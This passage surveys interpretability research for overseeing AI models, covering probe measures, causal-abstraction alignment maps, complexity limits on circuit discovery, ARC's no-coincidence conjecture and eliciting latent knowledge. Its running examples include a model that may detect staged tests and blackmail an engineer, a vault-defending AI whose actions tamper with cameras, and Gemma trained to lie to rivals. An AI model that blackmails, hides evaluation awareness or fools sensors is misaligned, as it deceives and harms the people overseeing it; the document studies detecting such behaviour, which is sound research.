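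*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel et al., 2020) proposes looking at the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity instead of choosing one ideal probe. A probe is then worth considering only if no simpler probe is at least as accurate. The whole trade-off is informative because it differs between tasks. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, adding a hidden layer to a linear probe raises its accuracy on parts of speech by only 0.1 points. But for finding which word each word depends on, accuracy rises from 89.0% with their simplest probe to 93.9% with two hidden layers. Some of the information about dependencies therefore seems to be in a form that simple probes can't use, though the larger probes may also be computing some of it themselves.

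### Did the reader find the answer or work it out?

The reader with a hidden layer gets a full bit from two raw coin tosses, but only by computing the exclusive-or itself. Because a language model's activations determine the text, a powerful enough reader could likewise recover the Kyle scenario from them, detect that the scene looks staged and report a test, regardless of whether the model had represented it as one. Training would reward this if the labels record which transcripts really were tests. Probes for truth and deception have the same problem.

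A simple check is to train the same reader on the tokens, or on activations from a network with random weights. If it does just as well, the original network's computation didn't help the reader. Voita and Titov note that ordinary probe accuracy is often only slightly higher for trained networks in such comparisons.

Researchers have also hoped to settle the matter by proposing an algorithm that the network might be following, changing the network's activations, and testing whether it responds as the algorithm would. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method has the same problem.

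In one task, a network receives four inputs and must output whether the relation between the first two, same or different, matches the relation between the last two. An obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the results. To test whether the network implements this algorithm, researchers run it on two different sets of inputs. They use an invertible function, called an alignment map, to rewrite an activation from each run in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the result for the first pair. They copy those coordinates from one run into the other, convert back to an ordinary activation, and let the network finish. The test succeeds if the network then outputs the answer that the algorithm would give if its result for the first pair were replaced in the same way. Researchers train the alignment map to make the test succeed as often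 as possible.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that performs it. The set of possible inputs must be countable, like the set of all finite texts. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct, and each possible output must be reachable from some activation at every layer. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly speaking, an unrestricted map can identify the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and select an activation that makes the network produce that output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

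The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so they also tried to train some. On the four-input task, with a small network, linear maps did worse at the deepest layer, which could suggest that the network no longer held the results of the separate comparisons there. More powerful maps, themselves neural networks, were almost perfectly accurate at every layer. They also exceeded 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

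The results were even more striking for language models, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm keeps track of the order in which the names appear. One model with 410 million weights began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The success of linear maps roughly followed the model's own and came close to perfect only once training was complete.

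Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in another form, but if they allow any map, they learn nothing about the network from finding one that works. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem with unrestricted maps to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, if any mapping is allowed, almost any physical object can count as running almost any program. They accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do with new inputs, which a contrived mapping is unlikely to do.

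Sutter and colleagues' results give this some support, since a map they trained on one set of names failed on another. A safety team can similarly train a reader on some kinds of staged scene and test it on very different ones. But success on the new scenes doesn't fully show that the reader found the information rather than working it out itself. A reader that is a large language model may have a good general idea of what a test looks like and so succeed by its own judgement. The test is more convincing for a linear probe, which has little ability to interpret a scene by itself.

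### Decodable information and information the model uses

Even if a simple reader finds an answer in the activations, the model may not be using it. Geiger and colleagues describe an example, a circuit for the four-input task. One part of the circuit records whether the first two inputs match. Another part works out the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies that answer. A reader could tell perfectly from the first part whether the first two inputs match, but setting that part to the wrong value wouldn't change the output.

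*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples from brains and artificial networks. Researchers can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models similarly encode grammatical properties that they don't need for their training task, and how accurately a probe can read a property is a poor guide to how much it matters to the model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods that break activations down into parts without looking at the rest of the network may find patterns that don't match the network's own computation.

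To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers can remove it and see if the behaviour changes. If a linear probe reads the information along a direction v of length 1, they can replace each activation h with:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The new activation has no component along v, so the probe gives the same score for every input. The researchers then run the rest of the network. They can also change the information, for example by giving h the component along v that it would have had for a different input. In the Kyle scenario, they might shift the activation away from "test" and see whether the model becomes more likely to blackmail him.

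A change in behaviour is better evidence than the probe's accuracy, but it still needs interpretation. The direction v may also carry other information, such as whether the scene is fictional, and that could have affected the behaviour instead. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. Hu and colleagues also point out that later parts of a network can partly compensate when researchers disable an earlier one. An intervention can also make a part seem necessary when it isn't. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupted the bird's singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region its song recovered. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that didn't depend on it in the long run.

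Geiger and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Harding, add that a part of a system represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. This requirement matters in practice for overseers. Suppose a model mistakes a real engineer's message for a test. A reader that judges the message for itself would correctly classify it as real, but the team needs the reader to report the model's mistaken classification, because that affects the model's behaviour. Cases where the model is wrong are therefore especially useful for checking a reader, although the team first needs other evidence that the model is wrong.

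### Costs that the measures leave out

V-information depends on the best function in the family V, however hard that function is to find. Suppose an opponent encrypts all messages with the same key. A short, fast program with that key built in can decrypt them, so if V contains all short, fast programs, the encrypted messages have a great deal of V-information about the originals. V-information doesn't account for the computation needed to find that program without the key. A team that trained a network on the encrypted messages would probably get an estimate near zero, because training wouldn't find the program.

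These measures also require labeled data. Although the online code favors a probe that learns from few examples, Alice has all the labels from the start. Linguists had already labeled parts of speech, but no one has a similar collection of labels for whether a model judged, without saying so, that a scenario was a test. A team can label transcripts by whether they really were tests, but a probe trained on those labels learns to predict whether a transcript was a test, which may not match what the model concluded.

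Finally, someone has to choose Y. A linear probe that could detect whether the model suspects a test doesn't help a team that never thinks to check. If the team does check, the probe's yes or no is easy to understand, but the probe may consist of 10,000 weights that don't explain the result. In principle, V could be the set of judgements that a trained person can make from an activation in ten minutes. To find the best of these, researchers would have to teach people to read activations and test how well they do, rather than adjust weights on a computer.

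## Is there always an affordable way to extract what a network contains?

V-information doesn't account for how much computation it takes to find a good reader. Computational complexity theory studies how much computation problems require, and researchers have used it to work out how hard it is to explain a neural network's behaviour.

Suppose a safety team has divided a model into 50 components and wants to find the smallest subset that is enough to keep the model from blackmailing Kyle in the blackmail test. They can test any subset by switching off the other components and checking whether the model still behaves the same way. Each component is either in or out, so there are 2^50 subsets, or about 1.1 × 10^15. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 36 years. With 60 components, it would take more than 36,000 years.

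Checking a proposed answer can be much quicker than finding one. If a colleague proposes a subset of 25 components, one test shows whether it is enough. But if the colleague also claims that no smaller subset is enough, testing every smaller subset would take about 16 years.

### Finding an explanation and checking one

Complexity theorists study how fast the work grows as a problem gets larger, usually in the hardest case. They call a problem tractable if some method always solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Trying every subset of components takes exponential time, because each extra component doubles the number of subsets.

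A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that someone can check in polynomial time. "Can five components or fewer produce this output?" is in NP because the components are the certificate. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for any of them would lead to one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe there is no such method, though nobody has proved it.

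In the class coNP, "no" answers have certificates, but a "yes" may have no short proof. Overseers often face questions of this form because they want to know that a model never does something. For example, a single bad transcript proves that the answer to "Does the model leave Kyle alone in every version of the scene?" is no.

### Which models are cheap to explain

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions. Its example is a journal that uses a program to reject papers. An author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or for a sufficient reason, which is a set of features, such as more than ten pages and a tiny font, that guarantees rejection whatever the rest of the paper is like. The author might also ask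 how many possible papers with certain features the program would accept.

The simplest of the three models is the perceptron, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A decision diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and decision trees are a special case. The third type is the multilayer network, with at least one layer of neurons between input and output. These are the results for yes-or-no features:

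| Problem | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that alters the decision | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count the accepted inputs | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

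Σ₂ᵖ is a class above NP. Theorists believe that even with a device that solved NP-complete problems instantly, solving the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ would sometimes require using it exponentially many times. #P-complete problems are at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP-complete problem.

Sufficient reasons are easy to compute for a perceptron because its features can be ranked. Suppose a perceptron rejects papers that score 8 or more, and gives 5 points for excessive length, 3 for a tiny font and 1 for each of two other faults. If a paper has all four faults, we can add up the scores starting with the largest. Length and font already total 8, so together they are a sufficient reason for rejection, and no single fault is enough. In a multilayer network, a feature may matter only in combination with others, so there may be no such ranking.

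Extraction can be hard because a multilayer network can compute any logical formula. Given a puzzle, one can quickly build a network that outputs 1 for exactly the inputs that solve it. Finding out whether the network ever outputs 1 then amounts to solving the puzzle. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) connects many hardness results for several types of model to the question of whether a model gives the same answer to every input.

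Barceló and colleagues' hardness results hold even for shallow networks with a small, fixed number of layers. However, a finer analysis, which relies on an unproved assumption, suggests that finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6. Relaxing the question may not help. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports that the problem is still hard for neural networks when a sufficient reason only has to work with high probability.

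Restricting a network's design can make its decisions easier to explain. In a neural additive model, each input feature goes through its own small network, and the model adds up the results. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), finding a smallest sufficient reason for such a model takes a number of verification queries proportional to the number of features, though each query is an NP-complete problem. But if the small networks may combine even a few features at a time, the problem becomes as hard as it is for neural networks in general.

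### The search for circuits

These results concern the features of a model's input. To explain what happens inside a network, researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that produces a particular behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed many versions of this search in multilayer networks, with individual neurons as the components. Transformers contain networks of this type, so this analysis also applies to searches for circuits among their neurons.

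Finding a circuit of limited size that reproduces the network's output on one given input is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Adolfi and colleagues also found it intractable to search for a small set of neurons that changes the output when researchers switch them off, fix them at a chosen value, or replace their activations with those from another input.

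They also found that, under standard assumptions, the main problems remain intractable for all the types of approximation they considered. These were circuits at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest, methods that get closer to the smallest size the longer they run, and three types of method that are only probably right or probably fast.

Looking only for small circuits makes the search manageable in a small network, but not in a large one. A network with 50 components has about 2.4 million subsets of five or fewer, which take two or three seconds to test at a million a second. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 8 × 10^17 subsets of five, which would take some 26,000 years to test at the same rate. Adolfi and colleagues show that the search for a sufficient circuit probably can't avoid this type of growth, even if the circuit's size, the network's depth, the size of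 its weights and the numbers of inputs and outputs are all small.

Some useful questions are much easier to answer. For example, a team can look for neurons whose activations are above a threshold on every transcript in one set and below it on every transcript in another. This takes one comparison per neuron per transcript. If the first set contains tests and the second contains real use, the search may find a neuron that responds to tests, though the team must still find out whether the model uses it. The team can also check whether a behaviour persists when any small subset of a chosen group of neurons is removed. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, so this takes at most about a million trials, however many neurons the rest of the network has.

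Adolfi and colleagues also describe a kind of circuit that is easy to find, which they call quasi-minimal. It reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one identified neuron whose removal would break it. They find it by binary search. They put the 50 components in any order and remove the first 25. If the behaviour survives, they remove about half of the rest, and if it doesn't, they put about half of the removed components back. After about six tests, they have a circuit that works but would break if they removed the next component in the order. The other components in the circuit may all be unnecessary.

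This may explain some mixed results with existing tools. An automated method that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023 tests a network's components one at a time and removes those that make little difference. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. That would explain why some circuits contain idle parts, or match the network on the researchers' examples but fail on other inputs.

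### How small is small enough?

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four standards for a small circuit and illustrates them with a toy network. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Component 1 copies x₂, components 2 and 3 copy x₁, components 4 and 5 output 1 if the inputs differ, and component 6 always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its components do. Components 2 and 3 cancel out, as do 4 and 5, so the output is always x₂.

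| Standard | Example from the toy network |
|---|---|
| Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Removing any component or combination breaks it | 2 and 4 |
| No circuit that works is smaller | 1 |

Components 1, 2 and 3 each look essential when removed one at a time, but 2 and 3 only cancel each other out and could be removed together. The circuit of components 2 and 4 has no unnecessary components, but it suggests that the network recovers x₂ indirectly, by comparing the inputs and then undoing the comparison. The network also copies x₂ directly, through component 1. A researcher who found either circuit would correctly identify what is enough to produce the output and might still miss the other route.

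Meeting the first standard takes a number of tests proportional to the logarithm of the number of components, and meeting the second takes at most about the square of the number of components. For a model with a million components, that is about 20 tests for the first and up to 5 × 10^11 for the second. At ten tests a second, the first search takes two seconds and the second could take about 1,600 years. Theorists count both as tractable, but the second could require far more tests than a safety team could run.

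Running a test can also take a lot of computation. Hadad and colleagues wanted circuits that match the network over a whole continuous range of inputs, rather than on a sample. They joined each circuit to a copy of the full network and used verification software to prove a limit on how far the two outputs could differ. In their experiments on image networks small enough for this software, tiny changes to the input were enough to make the outputs of circuits found by sampling differ from the network's. Certified circuits avoid this problem, but the method is a long way from working on a large language model.

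### The no-coincidence conjecture

Even if an explanation is hard to find, it would matter to overseers whether one exists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to explain neural networks mathematically, believes that one does. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

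ARC turned this into a conjecture about logical circuits, which are networks of simple operations on bits. The circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits, and it is reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. C has the property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which receives C and an "advice string" π and meets two conditions:

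- For every C that has property P, there is a π of polynomial length for which V accepts.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V doesn't accept for any π.

The property is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a chance of 2^(−n) of giving an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is therefore about

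(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and around a thousand of them should break the rule. The chance that none does is about 10^(−445).

Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that reverses every bit turns final zeros into final ones, and the advice could state this. The conjecture means that every circuit with the property has some such structure with a short description. The verifier has to accept all these circuits, but it must reject nearly all random circuits whatever advice it gets, so its decision must depend on something that random circuits lack.

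The advice is weaker than a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no discernible pattern. When the last n bits are zeros, the middle n bits can take only 2^n values, each with a 2^(−n) chance of violating property P, so the circuit has P with probability of about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier must accept the circuits of this type that have P. The only explanation for their having it is that the first n bits never change, so the verifier should accept when the advice shows this, even though most such circuits lack P. If the verifier had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false.

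ARC is interested in neural networks, whose good performance on training data would also be very unlikely with random weights. If the general principle holds, something about a trained network's structure should explain why it performs well, in a form that a computer can check quickly. ARC doesn't assume that people will be able to understand this explanation. It wants to use explanations for tasks such as estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic.

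### Doubts about the conjecture

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that, if true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because one couldn't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. The wording may also need revision. An early version, in which the surprising property was that a circuit always outputs 1, was trivial because a verifier could try a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without an explanation. ARC acknowledges that a cleverer form of sampling might make the current version trivial too.

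Others doubt the principle itself. The notes in *refuting NCP*, which discuss earlier versions of the principle, argue that it probably holds for many loosely structured, compressible systems but not in general. The post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that the conjecture, together with one plausible extra assumption, implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. Anyone who finds those versions implausible has reason to doubt either the original conjecture or the extra assumption.

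The gap between reversible circuits and neural networks is also large. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a step towards closing it by looking for networks with random weights whose outputs on different inputs are almost independent, which is necessary for estimating how likely a coincidence is. They found that the function each neuron applies to its input must average zero over normally distributed inputs. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't meet this condition, so outputs become more alike as depth increases. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from the function fixes this. They propose a version of the conjecture for such networks, in which the surprising property is that no input in a given set produces an output made up entirely of negative numbers.

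Dunbar and Aaronson argue that if the conjecture is true, rare behaviours probably leave detectable structure in a network. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect AI models to contain some. Both inferences go well beyond the mathematics, which concerns reversible circuits and networks with random weights rather than trained networks.

An overseer would also have to find the advice, and the conjecture doesn't provide a way to do that. Recent work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) focuses more on this problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an agenda built around the "matching sampling principle". According to the version in *Low probability estimation*, whenever one can estimate a quantity by running a model on random inputs, a method that analyses the model's structure can estimate it at least as well.

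In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's executive director Paul Christiano says he thinks all computational phenomena very likely have good explanations, but that there is a less than even chance that finding them for neural networks is tractable. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

### Are trained networks hard cases?

The hardness results show that no efficient method works on every network, but some very awkward networks are enough to make that true. Under cryptographic assumptions, some networks can have properties that no efficient inspection detects. But developers don't normally build networks to encode puzzles or hide secrets, and training may produce networks that are much easier to explain. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation of their work.

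Many problems that are hard in the worst case are manageable in practice. Software for finding inputs that satisfy a logical formula often works well, although the problem is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues show that one can translate the search for a circuit that works on a single input into this problem, so the same software might help. No such translation exists for circuits that must work on all inputs, unless widely held assumptions about complexity are wrong.

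Overseers may not need to find the smallest circuit. Fitting a linear probe to labelled activations is computationally easy, and if the probe reliably shows whether the model suspects it is being tested, it doesn't matter much that a full explanation is out of reach. Guaranteeing that the model will never blackmail anyone is a much harder problem.

Practical methods for finding circuits are also improving. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model that it considers. *MechRL* (2026) trains a program to find circuits by removing connections one after another, rewarding it for keeping the behaviour intact. After training on twelve behaviours, the program found working circuits for new behaviours without a fresh search for each, so much of the computation happens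 in the initial training instead of at each use. Both methods are consistent with the hardness results, because neither guarantees the smallest circuit.

Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far counts against the hope that trained networks have a convenient structure. They point out that different methods often disagree, and that the circuits these methods find are often unfaithful to the network. Complexity theory also limits how often a fast method can succeed on an intractable problem. But the disagreements don't show that the underlying search is hard, because they could equally come from crude methods or from networks with several working circuits, like the toy network above.

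Christiano's case for optimism is that training found the network's behaviour through an automated search, so a similar search might find the explanation with a similar amount of compute. He notes that people have discovered thousands of surprising mathematical facts by hand and have generally managed to explain them by hand too. It is uncertain whether this carries over to networks with trillions of weights, and ARC is prepared to abandon any method whose compute requirements grow faster than those of training.

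Researchers could get better evidence by searching small networks exhaustively. Thirty components have about a billion subsets, which take 18 minutes to test at a million a second. Researchers could then compare the circuits found by the fast methods with the smallest one. In larger networks, they could plant a known mechanism and check whether the methods find it. They could also measure how much more work an equally good explanation takes as models get bigger, and whether the number of components behind a behaviour stays small.

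Even tiny networks are still hard to explain completely. ARC maintains AlgZoo, a collection of small networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. One of them has only 432 weights. Christiano says ARC can't yet explain these networks to its own standard, which requires capturing all the structure a network has learned. An overseer who only wants to know whether a model suspects it is being tested needs a far less complete explanation.

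## Can a reader be trained to report what the model knows rather than what people expect to hear?

An overseer who only wants to know whether a model suspects it is being tested could train a reader to answer that one question. Training needs examples with correct answers, and people can supply these only for cases they can judge. But the overseer most needs the reader when the model has information that people lack.

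*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out this problem. ARC, which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

### The diamond in the vault

In one example, an AI system defends a vault that holds a diamond, often through sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. It uses a predictor, a model that takes the start of a camera recording and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system looks for actions whose predicted videos people would rate highly.

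A video can look good even though the diamond is gone. The actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond. More cameras would help, but a capable enough system might get around those too. Yet the predictor seems to have the missing information, since it could hardly predict what a tampered camera will show unless its computation reflected the tampering.

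Christiano and colleagues therefore want to attach a reporter, a reader that uses the predictor's internals to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They consider only plain questions like this one, and they list signs of knowledge instead of defining it. One sign is that some feature of the predictor's computation tracks whether the diamond is there and improves the predictions. A successful probe wouldn't be enough to show this, because probes can find information that a model doesn't use.

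### Two reporters that fit the same labels

The obvious plan is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can see what happened, and train the reporter on their answers. Developers would then hope that the reporter also answers correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault.

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and people both reason with Bayes nets, sets of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. The human net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

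A direct translator works out the human variables from the predictor's. It goes through the points until it finds the diamond, then checks which human category that location belongs to. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. The two compare as follows on the question of whether the diamond is in the room:

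| What happens | Label from people | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber tampers clumsily with the camera and takes it | No | No | No |
| A robber tampers in a way nobody could notice and takes it | No reliable label | No | Yes |

If people label only cases like the first three, the direct translator and the human simulator score equally well, so training doesn't favor either. But when some labels are wrong, the human simulator can score better by reproducing the mistakes.

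Developers could try to collect harder examples by having one person run the vault, try to fool the others, and then label what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator uses one that the observers overlook. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer gets this example wrong, but one that simulates a person who checks all 100 gets it right. That second reporter still misses any tampering that relies on physics nobody understands.

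AI assistants could teach people more physics, which would let them label more cases. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a network may discover things with far less computation than putting the same knowledge into a form people understand. They want a solution that needs only a little more computation than training the predictor alone, and the assistants might never catch up with the predictor within that limit.

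A more recent proposal, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, tells it which kind it faces, and then asks for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would want. The same doubt applies, since the model might extrapolate to the truth or only to what would satisfy a more thorough person.

### Penalising the way a reporter computes

If the labels can't decide between the reporters, a penalty on how they work might. Training would then minimise

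L(r) + λR(r)

where L(r) is the error of reporter r on the labelled examples, R(r) is the penalty and λ sets its weight. If both reporters answer every example correctly, L is the same for both and training favours the one with the smaller R.

One candidate for R is the reporter's complexity. A human simulator has to include a model of how people reason, while a direct translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. The translator could be simpler still if it answered only questions about diamonds. But its complexity can grow with the predictor, while the simulator's depends only on the human net. If the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields, specifying what counts as a person in those terms might take longer than describing human reasoning.

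A penalty on computation time looks more promising. A simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer even one question, whereas a translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has 10^13 variables, the translator may need to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question. The simulator's work doesn't grow with the predictor, so the simulator could be faster if inference in the human net is manageable. Some inference problems, such as working out the content of an encrypted message, are practically unlimited in difficulty, but they could defeat the translator too. Christiano and colleagues were still more hopeful about this approach than about their earlier proposals, because someone might find training questions that are hard for a simulator and easy for a translator.

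Developers could also let the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables it reads, and penalize it for all the computation needed to reach them as well as for its own. A translator can read the variables for the diamond as soon as the predictor has computed them, but a human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond, and leaves, and the screen rips an hour later. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, while the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips.

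In the counterexample, a more careful robber first makes the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens, and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber has tampered with the camera, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe before it is clear whether the theft will succeed. A reporter can then save computation by answering "yes" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. This shortcut causes no errors on examples that people label, so the penalty on computation may select for it.

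Christiano and colleagues also consider comparing a reporter's answers across many situations. In one example, the vault's defences and a tampering attempt each normally succeed 1% of the time, but the chance of successful tampering rises to 49% when the actions repeatedly access a certain place in memory. The predictor's computation reflects this, but people notice the memory access without seeing why it matters. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. Whenever it does, a human simulator treats tampering and successful defence as about equally likely, so it reports each about 25% of the time overall. It almost never reports both together, though two independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. A direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and successful defence 1% of the time, with no such correlation. Penalising the correlation would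 favour the direct translator, unless the human simulator can correct it with little computation. It might do so using a model much smaller than the predictor but good enough to show where people go wrong.

### When translating costs more than simulating a person

The penalties on complexity and time fail for the same reason. The complexity and time needed for translation depend on how the predictor represents the world, while those needed to simulate a person don't. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a cell's next state depends on its current state and how many of its neighbours are alive.

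In the example, people can see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They explain the changing totals by imagining objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. The predictor uses individual cells and the true rules, with no variables for objects.

To report an object, the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up and must compare every cell in that pattern with the grid. If the patterns become 1,000 times larger, the translator's description and running time grow by roughly the same factor. A human simulator needs only the totals and the rules for how objects behave. Christiano and colleagues assume that people's observations get coarser as the objects get larger, so the simulator's description and running time grow more slowly. With large enough objects, the simulator is both simpler and faster than the direct translator.

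The object's presence can be inferred from the cells, but doing so takes more work than predicting what people will say about the object. Like the two telephone directories, the predictor and the human description make different things easy to work out. Here, that difference favours a reader that predicts what people will say over one that reports whether the object is there.

Trained networks may not have a neat mismatch between particles and objects, and Christiano and colleagues didn't think one was very likely. They worried more about messy mismatches, in which people might not recognise the predictor's intermediate quantities as concepts. They wanted a method that would work even for these, so a counterexample only had to be possible. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%.

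### Probes for truth

Experiments have mostly used probes for truth and deception, which are about as simple as a reporter can be. A linear probe is too small to simulate a person, but it may be able to read what the language model has learned about people's beliefs instead of the truth. Christiano and colleagues also note that a reporter could reuse the predictor's model of people, so penalizing the reporter's size wouldn't rule out simulation.

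*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides some evidence that models represent belief and truth separately. It compares false statements that people in a past era believed with false statements that they didn't. A probe that separates these two kinds of statements uses a direction nearly perpendicular to the direction for truth.

In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find truth without any labels, called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into two versions, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no", and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The usual form of its loss is

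(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. A perfect truth probe therefore has zero loss, but so does a perfect probe for whether most people would accept the answer, or for any other property that holds for exactly one of the two versions. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method could detect whether a character in the prompt agreed with the answer.

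*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and several others on Llama 3.1 models. In one test, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a school maths problem from two options. When the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly reduced accuracy by less than five points.

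In another test, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements and similar claims were factually correct, but nearly every method gave answers that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. Methods that did well on maths were about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as they were about maths. Canavan and colleagues could see these failures because they had the right answers. They warn that in real use, where nobody has those answers, a method could fail without anyone noticing.

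### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Labels don't remove the ambiguity if they come only from situations where the model is supposed to be honest. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a simple game. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

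On trials with an ally, the true bit always matches the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on these trials may be reading either one. On trials with a rival, the two are always opposite, so the two interpretations make opposite predictions. Jayabahu measures the probe's performance with AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the two labels are opposite on rival trials, a probe with an AUROC of a for the true bit must have an AUROC of 1 − a for the answer the model is supposed to give.

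Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied to rivals on every trial. A probe trained on ally trials then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, so the model still represented the truth in a form that a linear probe could use. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu didn't test how much of the improvement came from the extra data.

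Ordinary testing may not reveal what a probe has learned. On Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfect on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. This is close to what Christiano and colleagues feared, except that the expected answer takes the place of human belief.

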